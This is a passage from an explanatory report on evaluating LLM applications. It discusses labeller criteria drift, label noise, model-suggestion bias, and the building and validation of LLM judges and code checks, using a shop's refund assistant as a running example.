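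Hashtags caused similar problems. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" from a tweet and sometimes wrote "Nike", and wondered whether the second version was acceptable. Another did not want Nike extracted at all if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, while a third wanted the name without the symbol. The last two participants received the same automated check, which looked for the "#" character, but it matched the grades of only one of them.

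Adding a criterion can make earlier passes wrong by the new standard, and reading a criterion more loosely can make earlier fails wrong. A labeller's standard can also change without the labels showing it. One participant twice failed outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The study was small and used a model from 2023. Its participants had answered a Twitter post about validating evaluators, and they worked for less than an hour. Most were new to the task, and people revise their ideas in the first half hour of learning one, so their standards might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce different ones. They compare the labeller to a teacher who updates a marking scheme as common mistakes appear.

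### Later tests of the effect

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for criteria drift in nutrition advice and mathematics teaching. Experts and ordinary users wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after reading the outputs. Experts changed their criteria in response to errors in the outputs, and ordinary users in response to gaps. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) reports a few similar additions. One participant, who was scoring patients partly on blood loss, added age as a criterion after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child.

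In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were much less steady, with a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed the noise. The researchers gave qualities such as originality and clarity nearly the same weight both times.

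Most of this variation is scatter around a nearly constant average, although the title refers to drift. Averaging more labels reduces scatter, but if the standard has moved in one direction, it only gives a more precise estimate of the new standard.

In a much larger dataset, voters did become harsher over time. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Comparing each voter with their own earlier votes gave a rise of 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from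 their first vote.

In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. People were rejecting more answers but still ranking them the same way. Voters wrote their own prompts, so harder requests might explain part of the rise in rejections, but rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-message English prompts.

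The likely cause is that voters have grown used to better AI in general, whereas people in the EvalGen study discovered new requirements by reading a particular model's outputs. The effect on the shop would be similar. If its labeller uses newer assistants at home, she may start to fail replies that she passed last year, and an unchanged product will appear to get worse.

Fixing failures might also change the standard that labellers apply. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people sorted items into categories while one category became rarer. People widened the rare category to include items they had previously left out when they got no feedback on their answers, but narrowed it when they did get feedback. A trace labeller seldom gets feedback, so once the worst failures are gone, she might begin to fail replies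 that are merely curt. The failure rate would then fall by less than the product had improved. This may not happen, because in more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, people without feedback did not reliably widen the category.

### Whether to write the rubric before reading

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria for judging an output. *AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading examples, because reviewers can focus so much on checking each item that they miss problems the rubric doesn't cover.

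Nobody can list in advance every way an open-ended reply might go wrong, and the wording of a criterion leaves some cases undecided until they come up. For example, "Explain every refusal" doesn't specify whether "This is outside our policy" counts as an explanation. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before judging outputs.

The argument that people need to see outputs before they can set criteria is convincing for qualities such as clarity, but many requirements, such as the rule that no refund may exceed the price paid, don't depend on the outputs. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts often set criteria after reading only the prompt, and that these criteria tended to concern facts and preventing misconceptions. A team that waits for outputs before consulting its expert goes without this knowledge in the meantime.

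Writing criteria first also makes results comparable. If the shop tests one prompt in March and another in June, the difference in pass rates means little unless both sets of labels follow the same standard. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that people documenting an LLM judge record the concept they are evaluating, the criteria and their definitions, and how they validated any new criteria.

Writing criteria early also helps prevent the standard from shifting to match whatever the model does. When the EvalGen participants changed "all proper nouns" to "most", they may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to one the model could meet. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts, ordinary users and language models all wrote criteria about features present in the outputs they had read. They warn that such criteria, particularly when written by models,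 can overfit to flawed responses. If the refund assistant never offers a replacement kettle, the labeller won't see a good offer in any trace and may never think to require one.

A team can test a proposed change to a criterion by asking whether it would still want the change if the model easily met the original criterion. A change proposed because customers don't mind the behaviour passes this test, but one proposed because the model nearly always gets it wrong does not.

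Labellers who share a rubric can still change their standards and disagree with each other, as evaluators did over three rounds in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025). These evaluators merged the rubric's separate criteria into a few overall impressions, and tended to reward long answers with many references whether or not the references were credible.

It is probably best to write a short list of known requirements, read traces without being confined to it, and then revise it. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a version of this that starts with a baseline rubric drawn from the product's documented requirements. Experts then criticise actual outputs, and an LLM keeps or strengthens each existing criterion and adds a new one only where the criticism exposes a gap. Because the procedure never loosens a criterion, it prevents the standard from being lowered to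 match the model's outputs, but it would also preserve a rule that was mistaken from the start.

Revisions to a grading checklist need to be based on human verdicts. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), language models revised the checklists that LLM judges used to grade reports. When Claude Opus revised one set freely without labels, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Opus had added many checks that required advice on fixing the problems described, which almost none of the original checks did. One revision based on 36 labelled reports brought the share back above 80%.

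### Relabelling after a change

If the standard changes partway through a batch, labels from before and after the change are not comparable. Suppose the head of customer service decides after 60 traces that a refusal must name the rule behind it. She failed 5 of the first 60 traces (8%) and fails 8 of the remaining 40 (20%), so the assistant seems to have become much worse. When she rereads the first 60 under the new rule, she fails 12 of them, which is also 20%, so the assistant's performance had not changed.

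Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess outputs after they update their criteria. The shop only has to reread traces that contain a refusal, because the new rule affects no others. If 15 of the first 60 traces contain one, rereading them at three minutes each takes 45 minutes. If the shop writes down each change with its date and an example, it can tell which old labels the change affects.

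This works only for changes the labeller notices. To detect gradual ones, the team can mix some unmarked old traces into each new batch and compare the new verdicts with the original ones. Chen and colleagues tested a statistical form of this idea. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly change in harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

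They had hundreds of thousands of votes, whereas the shop, with 30 repeated traces, could detect only a large shift. If six verdicts changed and all six went from pass to fail, that would be fairly strong evidence, since chance would produce six changes in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Three changes in the same direction would be weak evidence of a shift. Borderline traces are the most useful to repeat because a small change in the standard will affect them first.

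### One expert or several labellers

*AI Evals* recommends appointing a "benevolent dictator", a single domain expert who understands the users and has the final say on quality. In a small team, this avoids long arguments and lets someone settle borderline cases. However, one person's labels provide no check on that person's blind spots. The team can measure the expert's consistency by having them relabel some traces, but they may make the same mistake both times.

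Adding labellers can distort the results if the team doesn't plan for it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings over five months. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and took about half of each later batch. The second reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first on the same batches. That difference would lower a batch's average by about 0.4 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.79), even if the agent had not changed.

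The raw scores therefore flattened, while the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. From the raw scores alone, the firm could have concluded that months of improvements had achieved very little. Both reviewers had worked on the same batches, so Zhang and Esposito could estimate how much stricter one was than the other and correct the scores. They had to assume that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant, which the evidence on drift gives some reason to doubt.

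When the shop brings in a second labeller, both people should independently label some of the same traces. Their disagreements help improve the definitions. Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "This item is outside our returns window." One labeller passes the reply because it gives a reason. The other fails it because the customer still doesn't know how long the window is. They may agree about what happened but disagree about what an explanation is for. The head of customer service can then rule that a refusal must state the time limit, add this reply to the guidelines as an example, and have both people recheck their labels on other refusals.

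A majority vote would have settled the label for that trace but given the team no rule for the next one. Votes are more useful when everyone accepts the same definition and someone has carelessly misread the trace. The team can check that the written rule is clear enough by giving the revised guidelines to someone who was not part of the discussion.

Outsourcing makes it harder to refine the guidelines. An outside firm can provide several labellers at once, but their guidelines contain only the criteria already written down. If reading the traces reveals new criteria, outside labellers need a way to report unexpected problems and get a ruling. The shop also loses what its own staff would have learned about customers and the product by reading the traces themselves.

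Some of what outsiders miss may not be in the transcript. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven people held 200 conversations with language models and recorded, turn by turn, what the model had done and what they would have preferred. Eleven models then tried to reproduce these answers from the transcripts. Every model did worse on preferences, with accuracy between 77% and 83%, compared with at least 83% on observed behaviour. Human readers might do better, but they would still have to infer what the customer wanted, while someone who has handled the shop's complaints for years has more to go on.

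### When more than one verdict is defensible

A single reader may also think it equally reasonable to pass the reply about the returns window, because it names the rule, or to fail it, because it leaves out the time limit. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise when context is missing or the definition of the quality being judged is incomplete.

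A pass/fail form makes the labeller choose one verdict and discards the other. Suppose many people label the reply, and 40% of them fail it. Two very different situations could produce that figure:

| | Only "fail" is reasonable | Only "pass" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation A** | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| **Situation B** | 10% | 30% | 60% |

In situation B, the 60% of people who find both verdicts reasonable choose between them at random, so 30% of people fail the reply this way. Adding the 10% who are certain it should fail gives 40%, the same as in situation A. But 70% of people consider a fail defensible in situation B, compared with only 40% in situation A. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, the forced choices cannot distinguish such situations unless the instructions specify what to do when both verdicts seem right.

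This affects the choice of a judge, because a language model may resolve the same uncertainty differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They measured agreement with forced choices, the usual method, and with *response sets*, in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choices but was 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small. This was the largest loss they found from choosing a judge by forced choices.

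One remedy is to give labellers a third option, such as "maybe", and tell them to use it whenever both pass and fail are reasonable. This is narrower than a general "unsure" button, which labellers might also press because the log is incomplete. The team can then decide how to count these cases for each purpose. The shop might count a "maybe" about a payment as a fail and a "maybe" about tone as a pass.

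When one expert is in charge of a product, a ruling is often better than a permanent third category. The head of customer service can decide that refusals must state the time limit, and replies that omit it then fail. Response sets are more valuable when several teams with different needs share a judge, or when nobody has the authority to settle the question. A team can also try them on a small sample. If labellers mark both verdicts on a fifth of the traces, the definition needs work before anyone tunes a judge to it.

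### How a model's suggestions affect the labeller

Teams often try to save time by showing labellers a model's verdict and asking them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment on this practice with 410 paid online workers. Five people read each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 and marked the themes that applied, and a majority vote decided each label. Only some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

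Without suggestions from GPT-4, the workers' majority labels included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also reported more confidence in their answers with suggestions.

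The suggestions also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, though its answers were the same. The number of excerpts counted under one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

Some of these changes may be improvements, because a suggestion can point out something that people overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, gives the example of an Italian speaker who says that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. Annotators missed this sign that the speaker might be vegetarian, but a model flagged it. However, labels that a model has influenced cannot serve as an independent test of that model, even if they are more accurate. The workers were not experts and the themes were open to interpretation, so the head of customer service might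 resist bad suggestions more often than they did.

Even a little influence on the labeller would spoil the test of the shop's judge. In the earlier comparison on 100 traces, the judge missed 2 of the 10 failures. If the labeller had seen its verdicts first and accepted those two passes, her labels would have contained only 8 failures, all caught by the judge. Its measured catch rate would have risen from 80% to 100% even though the judge had not changed.

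The annotation team in *WhoSaidIt* avoided this by revealing the model's answers only after people had made their own judgements. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. The shop could do the same, save the original labels, and use the revised ones to improve its definitions. Labellers should not see the judge's verdicts at all for the held-out set, the labelled traces that the shop keeps back for the judge's final test.

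### What label errors do to a judge's score

Labellers also make ordinary mistakes, and when failures are rare, a few mistakes can make a good judge look poor. Take 1,000 traces, of which 100 are true failures, and suppose the labeller gets 5% of them wrong at random. She passes 5 of the 100 failures and fails 45 of the 900 good traces. Now compare her labels with a perfect judge:

| | Labelled fail | Labelled pass | Total |
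|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fail** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Judge: pass** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge has made no mistakes, but it appears to catch only 95 of 140 failures, or 68%. The labelled failure rate is also too high, at 14% instead of 10%. In general, if p is the true failure rate and e is the share of labels that are wrong,

apparent catch rate of a perfect judge = (1 − e)p / [(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

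The second term in the denominator is the share of traces that are good but labelled as failures. As true failures become rarer, these mistakes make up more of the labelled failures:

| True failure rate | 1% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 69% |
| 10% | 92% | 68% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% | 50% | 32% |
| 2% | 67% | 28% | 16% |

Label errors also make an imperfect judge look worse than it is. Suppose the shop's judge actually catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 5.6% of good traces. If 5% of the labels were wrong, its measured catch rate would fall to about 56%, while its measured false alarm rate would hardly change, at 6.0%. An engineer seeing these figures might spend weeks trying to fix the judge when much of the problem was in the labels.

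How often two people agree gives a rough idea of their error rate. If both make independent mistakes on 5% of traces, they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Real labellers can agree less often. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two annotators working blind agreed on 84% of yes/no verdicts about whether a model had recovered a correct answer. Kappa was 0.68 for these verdicts and 0.54 on a five-level scale. If all their yes/no disagreements came from independent mistakes, each annotator would be wrong about 9% of the time. If 10% of traces were true failures, labels with that error rate would make a perfect judge appear to catch only 54% of failures.

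The easiest correction is to reread the traces labelled as failures. Of the 50 mistakes in the example, the 45 good traces that the labeller failed cause nearly all of the drop in the catch rate. The 5 failures she passed count as false alarms, but they make up less than 1% of the 860 passes. If a second reading of the 140 labelled failures has the same 5% error rate, and a trace stays a failure only if it fails both times, the perfect judge's apparent catch rate rises from 68% to about 98%. This requires rereading only 14% of the traces. The resulting labels would slightly understate the failure rate, because the passes are not reread.

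All of this assumes that mistakes are random. But the labeller and the judge may both be fooled by the same trace, such as one where a fluent, friendly reply announces a refund that was never made. If both pass it, the mistake counts as agreement and makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Rereading the disagreements or the labelled failures won't find such cases, so someone has to reread a random sample of the traces that both passed.

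## Building automated evaluators from labelled examples

After its first round of labelling, the shop decided to write a code check for refunds that the assistant announced but never paid, and to change the prompt so that the assistant explained its refusals. If unexplained refusals continue after the change, the team also needs an LLM judge for them, and it can use its labels and notes to build and test the judge.

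### Code check or LLM judge

*AI Evals* uses an assistant that manages contacts to illustrate when code is enough. The team asks the assistant to create a contact, then runs a program that searches the database for exactly one record with the right details. Nobody has to label the results, because the program tests the condition directly.

The shop's check can read from the trace whether the refund program succeeded, but recognising that the assistant announced a refund is harder. A search for the word "refund" would miss announcements such as "Your £40 is on its way" and "That's all sorted for you". The team could have the surrounding software insert a standard confirmation sentence that a program can find, or have a language model decide whether the reply promises money and use code for the rest of the check.

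Searching an output for listed phrases is a poor substitute for reading it. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes its checks without human help. SPADE wrote a function to keep criticism out of product descriptions by looking for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen used an LLM judge for the same criterion.

The practitioners who tried EvalGen generally preferred code for checking formats, counts and required phrases. One chose an LLM judge whenever no suitable function came to mind, and another liked judges because they tolerate output in an unexpected format. Several found judges harder to trust because they could not edit them as easily as code. Although all of them were programmers, one would read a function of about ten lines but only look at the results of a longer one.

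The number of criteria that code can check depends on the product. In the two tasks used to compare EvalGen with SPADE, five of the seven criteria given to EvalGen became code checks, including word limits and a ban on links. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model look for code checks to replace 75 criteria for summaries, medical conversations and chat replies, and it found none. However, it could choose from only four kinds of check, such as one for repeated phrases. Code can check more when a product has its own database and tools.

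A classifier can sometimes replace the LLM judge. Models such as Jev and Perplexity's Decider return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared these two with three of the cheaper LLM judges on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. A classifier needs the same testing against human labels as an LLM judge, and its mistakes may be harder to diagnose because it gives no reasons.

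### One judge per failure type

According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many types of error. A separate judge for each type is easier to align with human labels, and its verdict also shows which type of error needs fixing.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested part of this advice in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Experts had answered yes/no questions about whether responses followed each part of an instruction. GPT-4o then answered the same questions, either one per request or all together. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank everything in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.464 with separate requests and 0.167 with a single request, where the model's answers skewed heavily towards "yes". The gap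 was almost the same for Llama 3.1 70B.

Separate requests had a less consistent advantage in essay scoring. With GPT-4o, they did significantly better in 6 of 13 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. A single overall rating of how well a response followed its instructions reached a tau of 0.536, higher than the separate yes/no answers. The ratings used a different scale, so the higher tau doesn't show that they were more accurate. Still, splitting a judgement into parts evidently doesn't guarantee better agreement.

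Newer models may not need a separate request for each criterion as much. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that assess both images and text, found that GPT-5 matched human preferences better when it considered all the criteria in one request. But when a model gives several verdicts together, one can still influence the next. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their LLM judges with the criteria together and separately, and reached the same main conclusions.

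Separate judges are therefore useful more because they are easier to test and fix than because they are more accurate. If the shop has one judge for refusals and another for tone, it can measure a catch rate for each and change one without affecting the other. It can also give each judge only the parts of the trace that judge needs. If separate requests cost too much, the shop can ask for several verdicts in one request and test each verdict separately.

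False alarms accumulate across separate judges. If five judges each fail 5% of good traces, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of good traces (1 − 0.95⁵) will get a fail from at least one judge. A team that treats any single fail as a failed trace needs to check the false alarm rate of the whole set of judges.

### Dividing the labels

*AI Evals* suggests dividing the 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure type into three sets. The training set, 10% to 20% of the total, supplies examples for the judge's prompt. The development set, 40% to 45%, is for comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels and improving the prompt. The held-out set, the remaining 40% to 45%, is for one final test. When possible, the development and held-out sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

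These recommendations can all be met only towards the upper end of the range. A set with 30 passes and 30 failures has 60 examples, which is 45% of about 133 labels. With only 100 labels, a balanced held-out set would contain at most 22 or 23 failures.

Suppose the shop labels 200 refusals, half of which lack an explanation. It puts 40 in the training set and 80 in each of the other two sets, so the final test of the judge uses 40 failures and 40 passes. The team has to search for the failures because they occur in only about 2% of conversations.

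If the team finds failures by running an early version of the judge and labelling what it flags, the held-out set will contain mainly failures that such a judge can detect, and the measured catch rate will be too high. A safer method is to label conversations selected for a reason unrelated to the verdict, such as every refusal from a given week.

Closely related examples should also stay in the same set. Han and Kim kept all summaries of one article together, so that no source text appeared in both their development and evaluation data. The shop could do the same with repeated conversations from one customer or with invented requests based on one template.

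### What the recommended numbers can show

The first judge in this report caught 8 of 10 failures. That result fits a wide range of true catch rates, which the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions from small samples, can estimate:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of human-labelled failures, p is the share the judge caught, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table gives the interval for judges that catch 80% of the failures in their test.

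| Failures in the test | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

With 10 labelled failures, the team cannot rule out that the judge misses half of all failures. With 50, it can be fairly confident that the judge catches at least two thirds. Going from 50 to 200 halves the width of the confidence interval for the share of failures caught but takes four times as much labelling, so 30 to 50 is a reasonable compromise when a missed failure does little harm. That is too few to show that a judge catches nearly every failure, because even if it caught all 50, the interval would extend down to 93%.

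Passing examples matter for the same reason. In the first judge's test, 5 false alarms among 90 good traces gave a rate of 5.6%, but the interval runs from about 2% to 12%. On thousands of good traces, the low end would produce a manageable number of false alarms, and the high end would produce six times as many.

### Writing the judge's prompt

The prompt can begin with the definition of the failure type, including any rulings on borderline cases. The shop's might read:

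> Decide whether the assistant refused a refund without explaining why. An explanation names the rule and its limit, such as "we accept returns for 30 days". An apology or a statement that the item is ineligible does not count as an explanation. Accept an explanation given anywhere in the conversation. Write one sentence of reasoning, then "pass" or "fail".

The team then adds a few examples from the training set, with the labeller's notes. The best examples are near the boundary between pass and fail, such as "This item is outside our returns window", with the note "Fail: the customer still doesn't know how long the window is."

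Relevant examples can help considerably. When Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o three scored essays on the same topic, along with extra context and a separate request for each criterion, its tau with human scores for word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554. For the yes/no questions about instructions, they added examples paired with questions other than the one being judged, and GPT-4o's tau hardly changed (0.464 to 0.471). The shop should therefore take its examples from refusals, even if it has more interesting ones from other failure types.

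Examples can also convey habits that the labeller never wrote down. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their LLM judges criteria but no examples, and did no tuning. The judges matched the human labels 70% to 80% of the time on two sets of yes/no criteria, one for chemistry answers and one for medical replies. On six of seven tasks with graded criteria, every judge gave lower scores on average than people did. The researchers suggest that unstated rating conventions could explain this.

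*AI Evals* advises against giving every judge the full trace, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse. The refusal judge needs the conversation and probably the refund policy, but not the log of database calls. If the team is unsure whether the judge needs the policy, it can rerun the judge on the development set without the policy and compare the results with the labels.

The sentence of reasoning helps people work out why the judge disagreed with a label, but it may not make the verdict more accurate. The official judge prompt for HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physicians' labels, asks for an explanation before the verdict. In Han and Kim's test, verdicts from this prompt agreed less well with the physicians' labels than verdicts from the plain scoring guidelines did, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

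### Deciding what a disagreement means

The team runs the judge on the development set and reads the traces where its verdict differs from the label. The judge is not always the one at fault. These four disagreements are invented:

| What the team finds | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reply states the 30-day limit, but the judge fails it because the customer is still angry | The judge | Add to the prompt that the customer's mood doesn't matter |
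| The assistant explained the rule two messages earlier, but the judge saw only the last reply | The judge's context | Supply the whole conversation |
| The labeller passed a long, apologetic reply that never gives a reason | The label | Correct it |
| The reply links to the policy page but doesn't state the rule | The definition | Ask the head of customer service for a ruling |

*AI Evals* recommends reading some disagreements by hand before starting automatic tuning, because rewording the prompt cannot supply missing context or correct a bad label. After a new ruling, the labeller has to recheck the affected traces in all three sets.

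The labeller should not see the automated judge's verdicts on the held-out set. If someone rereads only the traces where the judge disagreed and changes some labels to match it, the judge's score will improve even if the original labels were correct.

Asking more models is an unreliable way to settle a disagreement. Han and Kim had five AI judges from three companies apply the same scoring guides, and found the criteria on which the judges differed most. A model then rewrote those criteria without seeing any human labels. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria produced little of this gain, so the method had found the wording that divided the judges. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). For medical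 conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

LLM judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they make similar mistakes. In experiments by Rao and Callison-Burch, the LLM judges repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by the classifier Jev, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated them too. A second judge can therefore help find unclear wording, but a person has to decide what the wording should mean.

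### Overfitting and the final test

Every change that improves the judge's results on the development set also fits the prompt more closely to those examples. This is *overfitting*, and it can happen even if none of the examples appear in the prompt. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 40 failures, and each version has a true catch rate of 80%. If the versions made independent mistakes, the best one would on average appear to catch about 91%. Real versions share many mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions tried, and automatic tuning programs such as GEPA can try a great many.

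The held-out set gives a fair estimate because it wasn't used to make any of these choices. Suppose the refusal judge fails 33 of the 40 unexplained refusals and 3 of the 40 explained ones. Its catch rate is 82.5% (interval 68% to 91%), and its false alarm rate is 7.5% (interval 3% to 20%).

The held-out set has a far higher share of failures than ordinary traffic, so the judge's flags will be less reliable in use. In the test, only 3 of the 36 replies the judge flagged were false alarms. If one refusal in ten lacks an explanation, it would flag about 83 real failures and 68 good replies in every 1,000 refusals, so 45% of its flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person skims the 150 or so flagged replies, but not if the shop sends an apology for every flag, because 68 customers would get an unnecessary one.

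A held-out score somewhat below the development score does not prove overfitting. With 40 failures in each set and a true catch rate of 80%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points. If the gap is larger, or the result is too poor to use, the team can revise the judge again, but it then needs a new held-out set, because repeated tests on the old one would turn it into a second development set.

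*AI Evals* suggests developing the prompt with a powerful model and then trying cheaper ones. The team should compare the models on the development set, before the final test, and repeat the validation if it later changes the model.

### How EvalGen chooses between checks

EvalGen automates part of this work. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the product's prompt, and the user edits them. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, as code or as judge prompts. EvalGen runs the candidates on all the outputs while the user grades some of them good or bad. It scores each candidate by its *alignment* with the grades, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and one minus the false alarm rate:

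alignment = 2 × catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate) / (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate)

The judge with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5.6% scores 87%. A check that passes everything or fails everything scores 0, because a harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, so the user can also set a maximum false alarm rate. EvalGen then keeps the best candidate for each criterion.

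EvalGen also chooses which outputs to show the user. An output that fails a check most others pass is more likely to be bad, so EvalGen alternates between outputs that look suspicious and outputs that look safe. When Shankar and colleagues simulated 16 grades per task, choosing outputs at random gave very uneven results, while this method and two similar ones did consistently better.

EvalGen's grades apply to the whole output, so an accurate check for one criterion can score poorly. If only 2 of the shop's 10 failed traces contain an unexplained refusal, a perfect check for unexplained refusals has a catch rate of 20% against the overall labels and an alignment of 33%. EvalGen can still compare two candidate checks for the same criterion, but a higher score is weak evidence that a check is good. Four of the nine study participants asked to grade each criterion separately, which would solve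 this problem.

The comparison of EvalGen with SPADE used two tasks. In one, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted information from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details. In the other, it wrote descriptions of 100 products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades and wrote its own criteria, while EvalGen received 16 grades per task and criteria the researchers had chosen.

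| Task | System | Checks | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
| Medical notes | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical notes | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |

For product descriptions, EvalGen caught about 50% more failures than SPADE with fewer than half as many checks. This suggests that choosing the right criteria can matter more than having many labels. But the two systems also select checks differently, so the human criteria may not explain all of the improvement. Both have high false alarm rates because SPADE could not find a usable set of checks until the researchers raised the limit on that rate from 10% to 40%.

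On medical notes, both systems missed about 18 of the 27 bad outputs. SPADE did no better with five times as many grades, so a shortage of grades is unlikely to be the main cause. Grades can only help a system choose among the checks it has written, so more grades won't help if no check detects the problem, or if the checks that do also flag too many good outputs. The published totals don't show which of these happened. Someone would have to read the missed outputs to find out whether the criteria left something out or the checks applied them badly.

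### Deriving the criteria from labels

EvalGen starts with criteria and uses grades to select the checks. Other methods start with human judgements and have a model work out the criteria behind them.

AutoCalibrate, from *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is an early example. GPT-4 reads small random batches of texts with expert scores and writes scoring criteria that would explain the scores. The method keeps the criteria whose scores correlate best with the experts'. GPT-4 is then given cases where its scores still differ strongly from the experts' and revises the criteria. The average correlation with experts rose from 0.578 without criteria to 0.638 on one collection of news summaries, and from 0.493 to 0.529 on another.

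The procedure uses the same expert labels to draft, revise and select criteria, so a team using it needs a held-out set. Shankar and colleagues object that the procedure also assumes the experts' standard is already settled, which is often untrue early in a product's life.

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) builds evaluation criteria from written feedback instead of scores. It used one comment per trace, with 100 traces from each of three collections of agent runs and 197 from a fourth. A model splits each comment into separate points and links each point to something the agent did. Another model groups similar behaviour, good and bad, into criteria with definitions and examples. An LLM judge then marks each trace positive, negative or not applicable on every criterion.

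The researchers measured coverage, the share of points in the human feedback that match one of the judge's marks. (In EvalGen, coverage means the catch rate.) The best coverage ranged from 60% for agents in social conversations to 88% for agents that use websites, and it was less than 5% worse on held-out traces. Removing the examples of behaviour from the criteria lowered coverage by up to 30%, which is further evidence that a definition alone is not enough.

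People who checked samples of the judge's marks accepted an average of 92% as fully correct. Independent labels might give a lower figure, because the experiment with GPT-4's suggested themes showed that people tend to accept a model's answers when they review them. For the shop, the most relevant use of AutoLibra would be to turn the labeller's notes into draft definitions for judges.

A label without a note contains much less information. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *AutoMetrics* for teams that have only thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks or ratings. A model writes 17 candidate judges, and the system can add measures from a library of 48. The system then uses regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, to find the candidates that best predict the human marks and to weight them. It keeps five by default.

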